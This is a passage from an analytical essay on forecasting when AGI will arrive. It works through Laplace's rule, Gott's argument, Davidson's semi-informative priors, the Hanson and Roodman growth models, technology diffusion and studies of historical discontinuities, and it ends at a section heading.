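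For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging that over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + k failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next k trials also fail, (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so the chance of at least one success among them is k/(n + k + 1). For the next trial alone, this is 1/(n + 2). Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by attempts, gives the same result.

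Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI by counting each year from 1956 as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/81, or about 20 percent. (He used 2036 throughout because Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years.)

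He did not accept the 20 percent, because the rule has two faults. First, before any failures, it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance (10/11) in the first ten. Even the organisers of the Dartmouth conference did not claim odds like that for AGI. Second, these high starting odds also raise later estimates. Someone who was less confident in 1956 would have a lower estimate in 2020 after seeing the same failures.

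The other fault is that the forecast for the first decade depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials. The choice matters less as failures accumulate. Given the failures up to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 19.5 and 20 percent whether trials last a month, a year or two years.

### Gott's argument

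Forecasters can avoid choosing a trial length by treating time as continuous. As trials become shorter, the 1 in Laplace's formula matters less, and the chance of success in the next t years after T years of failure approaches t/(T + t). In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which gives this formula for an event that has never happened. With 64 years of failure as of 2020, the formula gives a 16/80, or 20 percent, chance of AGI by 2036.

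The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula in 1993 by another route. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a moment that is not special in its history. They are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime, so there is a 50 percent chance that they are in the second half and that it will last no longer than it already has. More generally, a thing that has lasted T years will end within t more years if at least T/(T + t) of its life is already past, and the chance of that is t/(T + t). Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. His argument gave even odds that it would stand for between 2 years 8 months and 24 years more, and it fell 20 years later. The same argument in 2020 would have given even odds of AGI by 2084, with a 95 percent interval for the wait of about 20 months to about 2,500 years.

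The formula's weak point is its assumption that the present moment is not special. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. People don't conclude that it will probably come down within another month, because they already know that most buildings last much longer. They also know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their second year, yet the formula gives a project that has failed for one year a 50 percent chance of succeeding in the next. Davidson accepts the formula as an approximation for a project that has gone on far longer than anyone expected, because by then the failures outweigh people's initial beliefs.

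A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an EA Forum post about Davidson's work, argued that we may be unusually close to AGI. The number of people asking when AGI will arrive probably grows as it approaches. If that growth is exponential, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so within the last doubling before AGI arrives, so anyone asking now should expect a short wait. But people could have made the same argument during the AI boom of the 1980s, and they would have been wrong.

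### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson also counts trials, but he lets the forecaster choose the inputs that Laplace's rule fixes. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and receives only yearly reports on how much effort is going into AI and that AGI does not yet exist. He adds to the usual definition of AGI the condition that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work. He calls what this person should believe a semi-informative prior. It draws on common sense and the history of other technologies, but not on anything AI researchers have achieved. The prior depends on four inputs.

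| Input | Meaning | Laplace's value | Davidson's usual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | Chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 for a calendar year |
| Virtual successes | How firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate when failures come in | 1 | 1 |
| Regime start-time | When failures begin to count as evidence | 1956 | 1956, with some weight on 2000 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year, or a 1 percent increase in research or in compute |

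If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). For example, after 100 failures, a forecaster who started at 1/100 will be at 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/1,100 was far too strong a reaction to failures that were not very surprising, and the drop to 1/110 too weak. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 1 virtual successes. The choice within that range makes little difference. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6 percent with 0.5 virtual successes and 4.2 percent with one.

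With one virtual success, the calculation becomes simple enough to do by hand. After n failures, the next trial fails with probability (N − 1 + n)/(N + n). Multiplying such terms for k trials in a row, each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k). The chance of success in the next k trials is therefore

k/(N − 1 + n + k).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting n to 0 shows that a first-trial probability of 1/N implies even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials. Someone in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given AGI even odds of arriving by about 2255.

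The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate if ancient years count for less than modern ones. Starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, changes the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 4.1 percent. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amounted to only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate came to about 3 percent. If every year counted equally, it would be 0.2 percent.

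Starting in 2000 raises it to 4.8 percent. He considered that year because it was roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine as fast as the human brain, according to a colleague's estimate of the brain's speed. A forecaster who chooses this date is already relying on hardware, even if every trial is a calendar year.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters most, but nobody can observe it. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes by asking how often or how soon projects of each kind succeed, then working backwards. For instance, if a quarter of such projects succeed within 100 years, then 100/(N − 1 + 100) = 1/4, so N is about 300 and the first-trial probability is about 1/300.

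| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; a conservative estimate is 1/300 and an optimistic one 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies of high impact that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | About 10 attempts, from which he expected fewer than 0.5 successes in ten years | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 if he expected fewer than 0.25 | Weakly |
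| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class resembles AI research most closely, but its 11 examples are all successes. Using their median of 75 years without adjustment would give a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The conservative estimate of 1/300 is meant to allow for fields that tried and failed, but he guessed the size of that allowance because he had no matching list of failures. Reviewers suggested some candidates for such a list, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Adding those would lower the estimate, though a critic could reply that experts never considered most of them feasible, as they do AGI.

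The class of technologies under development in 2020 provides a check on the method. Scientists are pursuing many technologies that could change the world, and if each had as good a chance as an optimist gives AGI, several would arrive every decade. Far fewer do, so the chances must be lower on average. The historical class also puts a ceiling on the estimate. In any given year, AGI cannot be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind, and there have been very few of those. This puts a number on the common objection that AGI would be too momentous to be plausible. The ceiling of 1/130 per year is a fairly mild constraint, since it is well above the figure he chose.

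The conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected without selecting problems for their difficulty. But they are the least relevant to AGI, because a proof often comes from one person or a few people and doesn't require building anything.

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and did not combine them with a formula. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and wrote that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. The comparisons are also open to dispute, as in any outside view. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would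 have made that chance 15 percent.

### The same calculation six years later

At the end of 2020, there had been 64 failures and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in those 16 years was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures and 10 years will remain, so the chance will be 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent. The chance also falls for the other first-trial probabilities.

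| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

This fall is almost entirely due to fewer years remaining until 2036, rather than to learning that AGI is harder than it seemed. The chance of success in the following year drops only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the estimate for a new 16-year period starting at the end of 2026 would still be 4.2 percent. The figure for 2036 would fall by the same amount whether AI systems had learned nothing new since 2020 or were one step short of AGI, so long as researchers had kept trying. Davidson lists the method's failure to account for such differences among its weaknesses, and intended forecasters to adjust the result for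 what they know about AI itself.

The table also shows that the record of failure proves little in either direction. With one virtual success and yearly trials from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 20 percent in 2020 or 12.5 percent at the end of 2026, however high the first-trial probability. Anyone who puts it at 50 percent is relying on other evidence or on a different way of counting attempts. But the failures do not justify great scepticism either. A forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gets 1.5 percent in 2020 and would have got 1.6 percent by ignoring the 64 failures, so nearly all of that doubt was already there in 1956. People who say that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing for decades therefore need another reason for thinking it very hard.

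### Researchers and compute as trials

Far more people were working on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so Davidson tried counting research instead of calendar years, with each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years so far as one trial. He justified this with a standard economic model in which technology improves at the rate δLA^φ, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, as studies of twentieth-century research suggest, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is all the research done so far. Each 1 percent increase in R then raises A by the same percentage each time. If equal percentage gains in technology are equally likely to lead to AGI, then each 1 percent increase in research has the same chance of leading to it.

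He also considered giving every researcher-year the same chance of producing AGI, but that had strange results. Because the field was growing exponentially, nearly all the probability fell within a period of about 20 years. If that period passed without AGI, and the field kept growing for another thousand years, the forecaster would remain just as confident that AGI would arrive the following year.

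To convert research into trials, he compared the growth of AI research with that of research in general. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year. In logarithmic terms, the AI field was growing about two and a half times as fast, so each year of AI research counts as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failures become 159, the 16 remaining trials become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent, almost twice the calendar-year estimate.

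For compute, Davidson defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. To estimate how much compute is worth as much as a given amount of research, he used the OpenAI study of image classifiers that Cotra had also relied on. In that study, the compute requirement fell 44-fold, or between five and six halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. He therefore took one doubling of research to be worth five doublings of compute.

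By that conversion, one doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. He started from the compute a dollar would buy in 1956. Compute had doubled almost 59 times from that level by the training of GPT-3 in 2020, which counts as about 193 failures. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run then cost $100 million, compute would double another 11 times and the chance of AGI would be 7 percent. If it cost $100 billion, the chance would be 13 percent.

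His central figure for compute is higher still, at 15 percent, because he averaged this approach with three others that rely on biology. One assumes even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. The other two use the computation that evolution required, and count failures only from the point at which developers used as much compute as a brain performs in two weeks. That leaves hardly any failures to count, so the estimates are higher. He acknowledged that using biology departed somewhat from the spirit of his report. It brings back the quantities behind biological anchors, along with the compute requirement that nobody can measure.

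| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All of these are chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. The central column rises from 4 to 15 percent partly because of the late start in the compute versions. Much of the rest of the rise comes from growth in the number of researchers and the amount of compute, which increases the number of trials per year, and none of it reflects a new fact about what AI can do.

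Events since 2020 have made the dependence on hardware clearer. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI data that Alexander used in his retrospective on biological anchors. At that rate, the 11 doublings in the cheaper of the two projections took about six years instead of 16. If we count those doublings as failures and assume that the same growth continues, the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated at the end of 2026, is about 10 percent. That is up from 7 percent in 2020, purely because developers bought chips faster than expected, whereas the calendar-year estimate has fallen. If developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs tomorrow, the compute-based estimate would fall to zero because there would be no more trials, even if researchers kept finding better methods.

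### Combining the versions

Davidson gave each definition an initial weight, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights for the lack of AGI by 2020. If the chance of no AGI by then was 50 percent under one definition and 25 percent under another, equal initial weights on the two would become two thirds and one third.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
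| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

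He chose the weights by intuition. Adjusting them for past failures reduces the influence of the most optimistic versions, and a more optimistic starting assumption can even produce a lower forecast. Suppose a forecaster using calendar years starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.7 percent, but with a first-trial probability of 1/10 it is 5.9 percent. The higher first-trial probability makes 64 years of failure more surprising, which raises the chance that AGI is impossible to 67 percent.

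Davidson's central estimate is much lower than the hardware-based forecast in Cotra's draft report, which had appeared about six months earlier. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI before 2100 at 78 percent, while Davidson put the chance of AGI at 20 percent. The gap for 2036 was smaller, at about 15 percent against 8. For readers who thought they could already rule out AGI by 2025, Davidson also calculated the probability assuming it had not arrived by then, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. If nothing built by the end of 2025 met his definition of AGI, 4.6 percent is roughly what his full model implied at the start of 2026, using the growth rates he had assumed in 2021.

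### The reviews

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary written for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Davidson thanks the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern for reviewing the full report. Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to dig for them. That is a fair worry about a forecast with so many adjustable inputs, although the published version lists the main ones in a table near the beginning.

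One reviewer thought the central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single figure, but would not have bet money on it and objected to having a single figure at all. Someone who knows nothing about a coin will give heads a 50 percent chance, as will someone who has tested it thoroughly and found it fair. Averaging many versions of a forecast into one number similarly hides how much is known, which can affect what people should do.

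Davidson illustrated the point in his reply. Suppose preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. AGI is near in only one of five equally plausible models. Preparing is then worth 0.6 on average, so a person who maximises expected value will not prepare. A person who minimises the worst possible regret will prepare, because preparing can turn out at most 1 worse than not preparing, while not preparing can turn out 2 worse than preparing. Davidson agreed that combining everything into one probability suits only the first person.

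The same reviewer doubted that the chance of success could stay constant from trial to trial. A government might turn against AI research, for example, or a country might attack a rival that had made a breakthrough. And if AGI requires three breakthroughs, the forecast ought to change after each one.

Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In this version, the chance of success is very low in the early years, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25 percent, so that only the timing changed. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two required achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. More requirements raise the estimate because they shift probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades, and because the forecaster does not know how many requirements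 are left.

If three independent achievements remain before transformative AI, and researchers have been attempting each since 1956, Laplace's rule gives each a 20 percent chance by 2036 and all three together only 0.8 percent. Independence is an extreme assumption, since a field that had just completed 997 of 1,000 steps would have good reason to expect the last three to be manageable. Still, the example shows that the odds depend heavily on how much work is left, and the method excludes evidence about that.

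### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the whole approach, arguing that it makes no sense to treat a "first trial" as clear-cut, let alone to give it a probability that bears on the success of every later trial. The commenter therefore called the result "not even 'semi-informative'" and "useless."

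The description of AI research is unrealistic. Researchers do not make one independent attempt at AGI each year, and nobody could have built it in 1957. Davidson admits this and suggests two partial remedies, starting the count later or using the version with several required achievements. His main reply, in the report's Appendix 12, is that the forecast doesn't need the trials. The four inputs produce a curve that shows how likely AGI is to arrive after each amount of effort, and a forecaster can adopt that curve directly. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that AGI arrives in year n is approximately (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)². A first-trial probability of 1/300 then expresses the belief that a serious field had a 25 percent chance of building AGI within its first century.

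He argues that other reasonable curves would give similar answers, though he says the argument is not watertight. The estimate depends on how high the curve starts, how quickly it falls at first, and how much probability it leaves for the distant future. He expects that changing the curve while keeping the same beliefs about difficulty would alter the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a forecaster who learned nothing from failure would get 5.2 percent instead of 4.2. At 1/100 the difference is larger, 15 percent against 8.9.

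The reply answers the complaint that a first trial has no meaning, because people can at least discuss whether 25 percent in a century was a sensible expectation in 1956, but it does not make that number better founded. It also applies only to people who are deeply uncertain about how hard AGI is. Someone with good reason to think AGI is unlikely to arrive before 2050 or after 2070 cannot express that belief with these curves. The method also had no record of accuracy when Davidson published his forecast. An obvious test would be to try it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but Davidson listed this only as future research.

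## What do economic history and the spread of earlier technologies suggest?

AI research has only about seventy years of history to forecast from. Estimates of world output go back much further, and economic historians know a good deal about how earlier technologies spread. Transformative AI would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, so a forecaster can ask how often growth has accelerated that sharply and when it might do so again, without considering chips or even AI.

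### Growth in steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his model, the economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a long time, until a faster mode of growth that started small becomes large enough to dominate. He found three such modes.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it began to dominate |
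|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

If two successive growth modes have outputs x and y, their combined output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The higher a is, the more abruptly the faster-growing mode takes over. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and the estimated a for that transition is 2.4. Industry complemented farming, and the estimated a is 0.094, which makes the transition so gradual that industry becomes the larger contributor only in 2020.

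Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next speed-up is similar in size, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the next transition is much harder to estimate. Hanson first assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, which put it in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed by the time of his 2000 revision. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067 or 2075. In the final version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

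Hanson also refitted his models using only data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds up four modes, predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it predicted that industry would not become dominant until 2060. He concluded that the model's timing was less reliable than its growth rates.

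Growth since 2000 has not matched the preferred version either. When two modes contribute equally, the formula gives a growth rate equal to the average of their rates, which is about 5.5 percent a year for farming and industry. World output has grown by 3 to 4 percent a year this century. Hanson's data include an allowance for better goods and services, but adding one to the recent figure would raise it by less than one percentage point.

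These calculations don't use hardware data, but Hanson did cite hardware trends to show that the fast growth they implied was conceivable. He pointed out that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years, and cited forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil that a desktop computer would match the human brain in the mid-2020s.

### One accelerating curve

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a paper written at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single equation. In words, the larger the world economy is, the faster it grows. In symbols, output y grows at the rate

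s × y^B,

where s reflects how much output people reinvest and B how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating and output reaches infinity at a definite date. The wait is 1/(B × g), where g is the present growth rate.

The full model adds a small depreciation constant and random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, so it gives a range of dates. Roodman fitted it to estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got a B of 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half. In the fitted model, the median year for infinite output was 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

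Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He does not expect infinite output, which would violate the laws of physics, but he thinks output could increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. In a simulation where economic activity used up natural resources, output soared and then fell to zero.

The equation has a plausible mechanism behind it. A larger population has more inventors, and each invention benefits more people because everyone can use a new idea at once. For most of history, extra output also fed more people, who then had more ideas. That loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and when Roodman fitted his model to world population alone, the median date moved to 2175. AI could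 restore the loop, because an economy that can manufacture its workers can turn output into labour without waiting for children to grow up. Some of those workers might also improve AI itself. Roodman adds that economists can explain accelerating growth fairly easily but have no equally simple theory of why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Even someone who gives no weight to the 2047 date therefore has a good reason not to dismiss another acceleration as impossible.

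### How much the fits are worth

The date deserves little weight. The formula above gives a 28-year wait from 2019 only if the economy was then growing by about 6.5 percent a year. Output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year, and at that starting rate the formula gives a date of about 2069. Roodman found this problem himself when he tested the model's fit. Each observation since 1960 falls lower in the model's predicted range than the one before, because growth has not accelerated as much as the model predicts.

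The predicted date also gets later as new data come in. Using data up to 2000, the model gave a median of 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later. With an older set of output estimates by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed. If output were on a smooth path to infinity in 2047, it would be almost 70 percent higher in 2026 than in 2019, but it is only a little over 20 percent higher.

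Earlier forecasts from the same equation have done no better. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used it to predict that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Five weeks before that date, the population is about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1 percent a year. When Hanson fitted a curve of this kind to his own data, it reached infinity in 2004.

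Critics also object to the ancient data, since nobody measured world output in 10,000 BC. Roodman multiplied an estimate of population by an assumed income of $400 per person a year, and for many later dates before 1500 he assumed that income had risen along with population. He took his margins of error from a database built for climate modelling, which gives plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC and 75 percent for AD 1. The figures for earlier periods are less reliable. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BC, but Roodman noticed that multiplying the land area by the population density behind that estimate gives almost 10 million.

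These errors affect the date surprisingly little. Raising or lowering all the figures in line with their uncertainty moved Roodman's median only to 2043 or 2050. One version that went further back, to 1 million BC, implied a 98 percent chance that the human economy would never have taken off.

A more basic objection is that productivity may not grow exponentially, let alone faster. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and finds that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. In Philippon's model, however, the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like Hanson's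 steps than Roodman's curve. Another increase is therefore possible, but none of these three brought anything close to a doubling time measured in weeks.

Both growth models forecast changes in economic output, not the arrival of AGI. If AI did cause output to take off in 2047, AGI would probably have to exist some years earlier, and how many years depends on how quickly the technology spreads.

### From invention to productivity

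Economists in 1990 were puzzled that rapid innovation in computing had come with disappointing productivity growth. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) suggested that the history of electricity could explain it. As History News Network summarises his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

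The delay came from the way factories were laid out and powered. Steam-powered factories had several floors built around one huge engine, with belts driving all the machines at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog summary of David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical drive in US factories in 1899. They took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half, and productivity growth rose by five percentage points in the 1920s.

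Computers took less time to affect productivity. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), AI's contribution to productivity has been modest so far. The article predicts, based on the experience with computers, that the effect will come faster than with earlier technologies of this kind, though perhaps without the spectacular growth some enthusiasts project.

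The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI will follow a similar path. They give electricity as an example of a normal technology, and write that "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan based on the essay, separates four stages: researchers develop a method, such as language models; companies turn it into products, such as code editors; early users try these out; and people and organisations adapt to them. Narayanan sees a big gap even between the first two stages, because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. He expects the whole process to take decades.

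Precedents give only a rough date for AI's productivity gains. Counting from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a delay as long as that of computers puts the gains in about 2047, and one as long as that of electricity puts them in 2062. Counting from 2012, when neural networks first won a major image-recognition contest, the dates are 2037 and 2052. Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for caution in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The argument is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to be confident that the effects will take decades.

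Adoption figures suggest that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, though the two are measured differently. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from about 4 percent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage each year. If AI follows such a curve at its current pace, half of US firms will be using it by about 2030, six years after it passed 5 percent. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5 to 50 percent of the power that drove factory machines. The AI survey, however, counts any firm that uses the technology, even one that only drafts a few advertisements with a chatbot. A fairer comparison might be with the share of factories in 1900 that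 had any electric equipment.

Diffusion studies forecast the delay between a capability and its economic effect, so they give no date for AGI. This partly explains why they seem to conflict with the growth models, but the two sets of numbers still cannot both be right. If runaway growth occurs in 2047 and the delay is 25 to 40 years, the technology responsible must have appeared between 2007 and 2022.

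The remaining disagreement is about whether AGI would spread the way tools do. Factory owners had to work out how to use electric motors and then train people to work with them. AGI could do much of the workplace redesign itself, and developers could copy it instead of training each new worker. Construction, permits and liability disputes would still take time. Electricity is therefore a good precedent for the AI systems that firms were adopting in 2025, but a weaker one for AGI.

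### Sudden jumps

Neither kind of evidence shows whether the capability itself will arrive gradually. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues looked for sudden jumps in earlier technologies. They measured each jump by how many years earlier a new record came than the past rate of progress would predict. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

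In 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
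- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Large, robust jumps appeared in 32 percent of the trends. This figure should not be taken as the chance of a jump in AI, because the team had chosen trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. A comment on the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that the figure is the share of strong candidates that passed the final test. The average rate of jumps was about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or 1 percent per decade, and even this is probably too high for technology in general. Before the study was complete, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described the default chance of a jump as "quite low" and the arguments for treating AGI as an exception as "uncompelling, but not decisively so". After seeing the results, Grace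 (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. Image recognition had only two years of earlier data. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. However, this test makes jumps hard to find in a fast-moving field. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, so the first nuclear weapons counted as a jump of about 7,000 years. AI changes so much in a year that a leap of three or four years could be very important, even though it would fall far short of the ten-year threshold.

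A jump in one measure may also have little economic effect. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. Large jumps were most common in single features of products, such as size, and the team found none in the six trends that came closest to measuring a product's overall performance. By analogy, a sudden leap on one AI benchmark would be weak evidence that AGI had arrived.

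The *Great Eastern* also shows how much a forecast depends on the curve being extended. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in warship sizes. But warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, like Roodman's, that reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes did not keep following it, and by most measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

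The study gives no date for AGI, but it suggests how steady progress can produce a sudden change. Aircraft had been improving in speed and range since 1903, but they could not set the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. A forecaster could have anticipated the jump by tracking the range of aircraft, but not by tracking only the speed of ocean crossings. AI could have a similarly sudden effect in jobs where a system is of little use until it can work without supervision. Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She had not examined this closely, but if it holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to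 the old trend.

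## How should one choose a reference class, and when do outside views mislead?

Davidson compares AGI with other ambitious technologies, while Hanson compares it with farming and industry. Both take an outside view, but a different comparison could have given them a very different answer. The research in favour of outside views offers little help in choosing a comparison, because it comes from settings where the right one was fairly obvious.

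### Where outside views have worked

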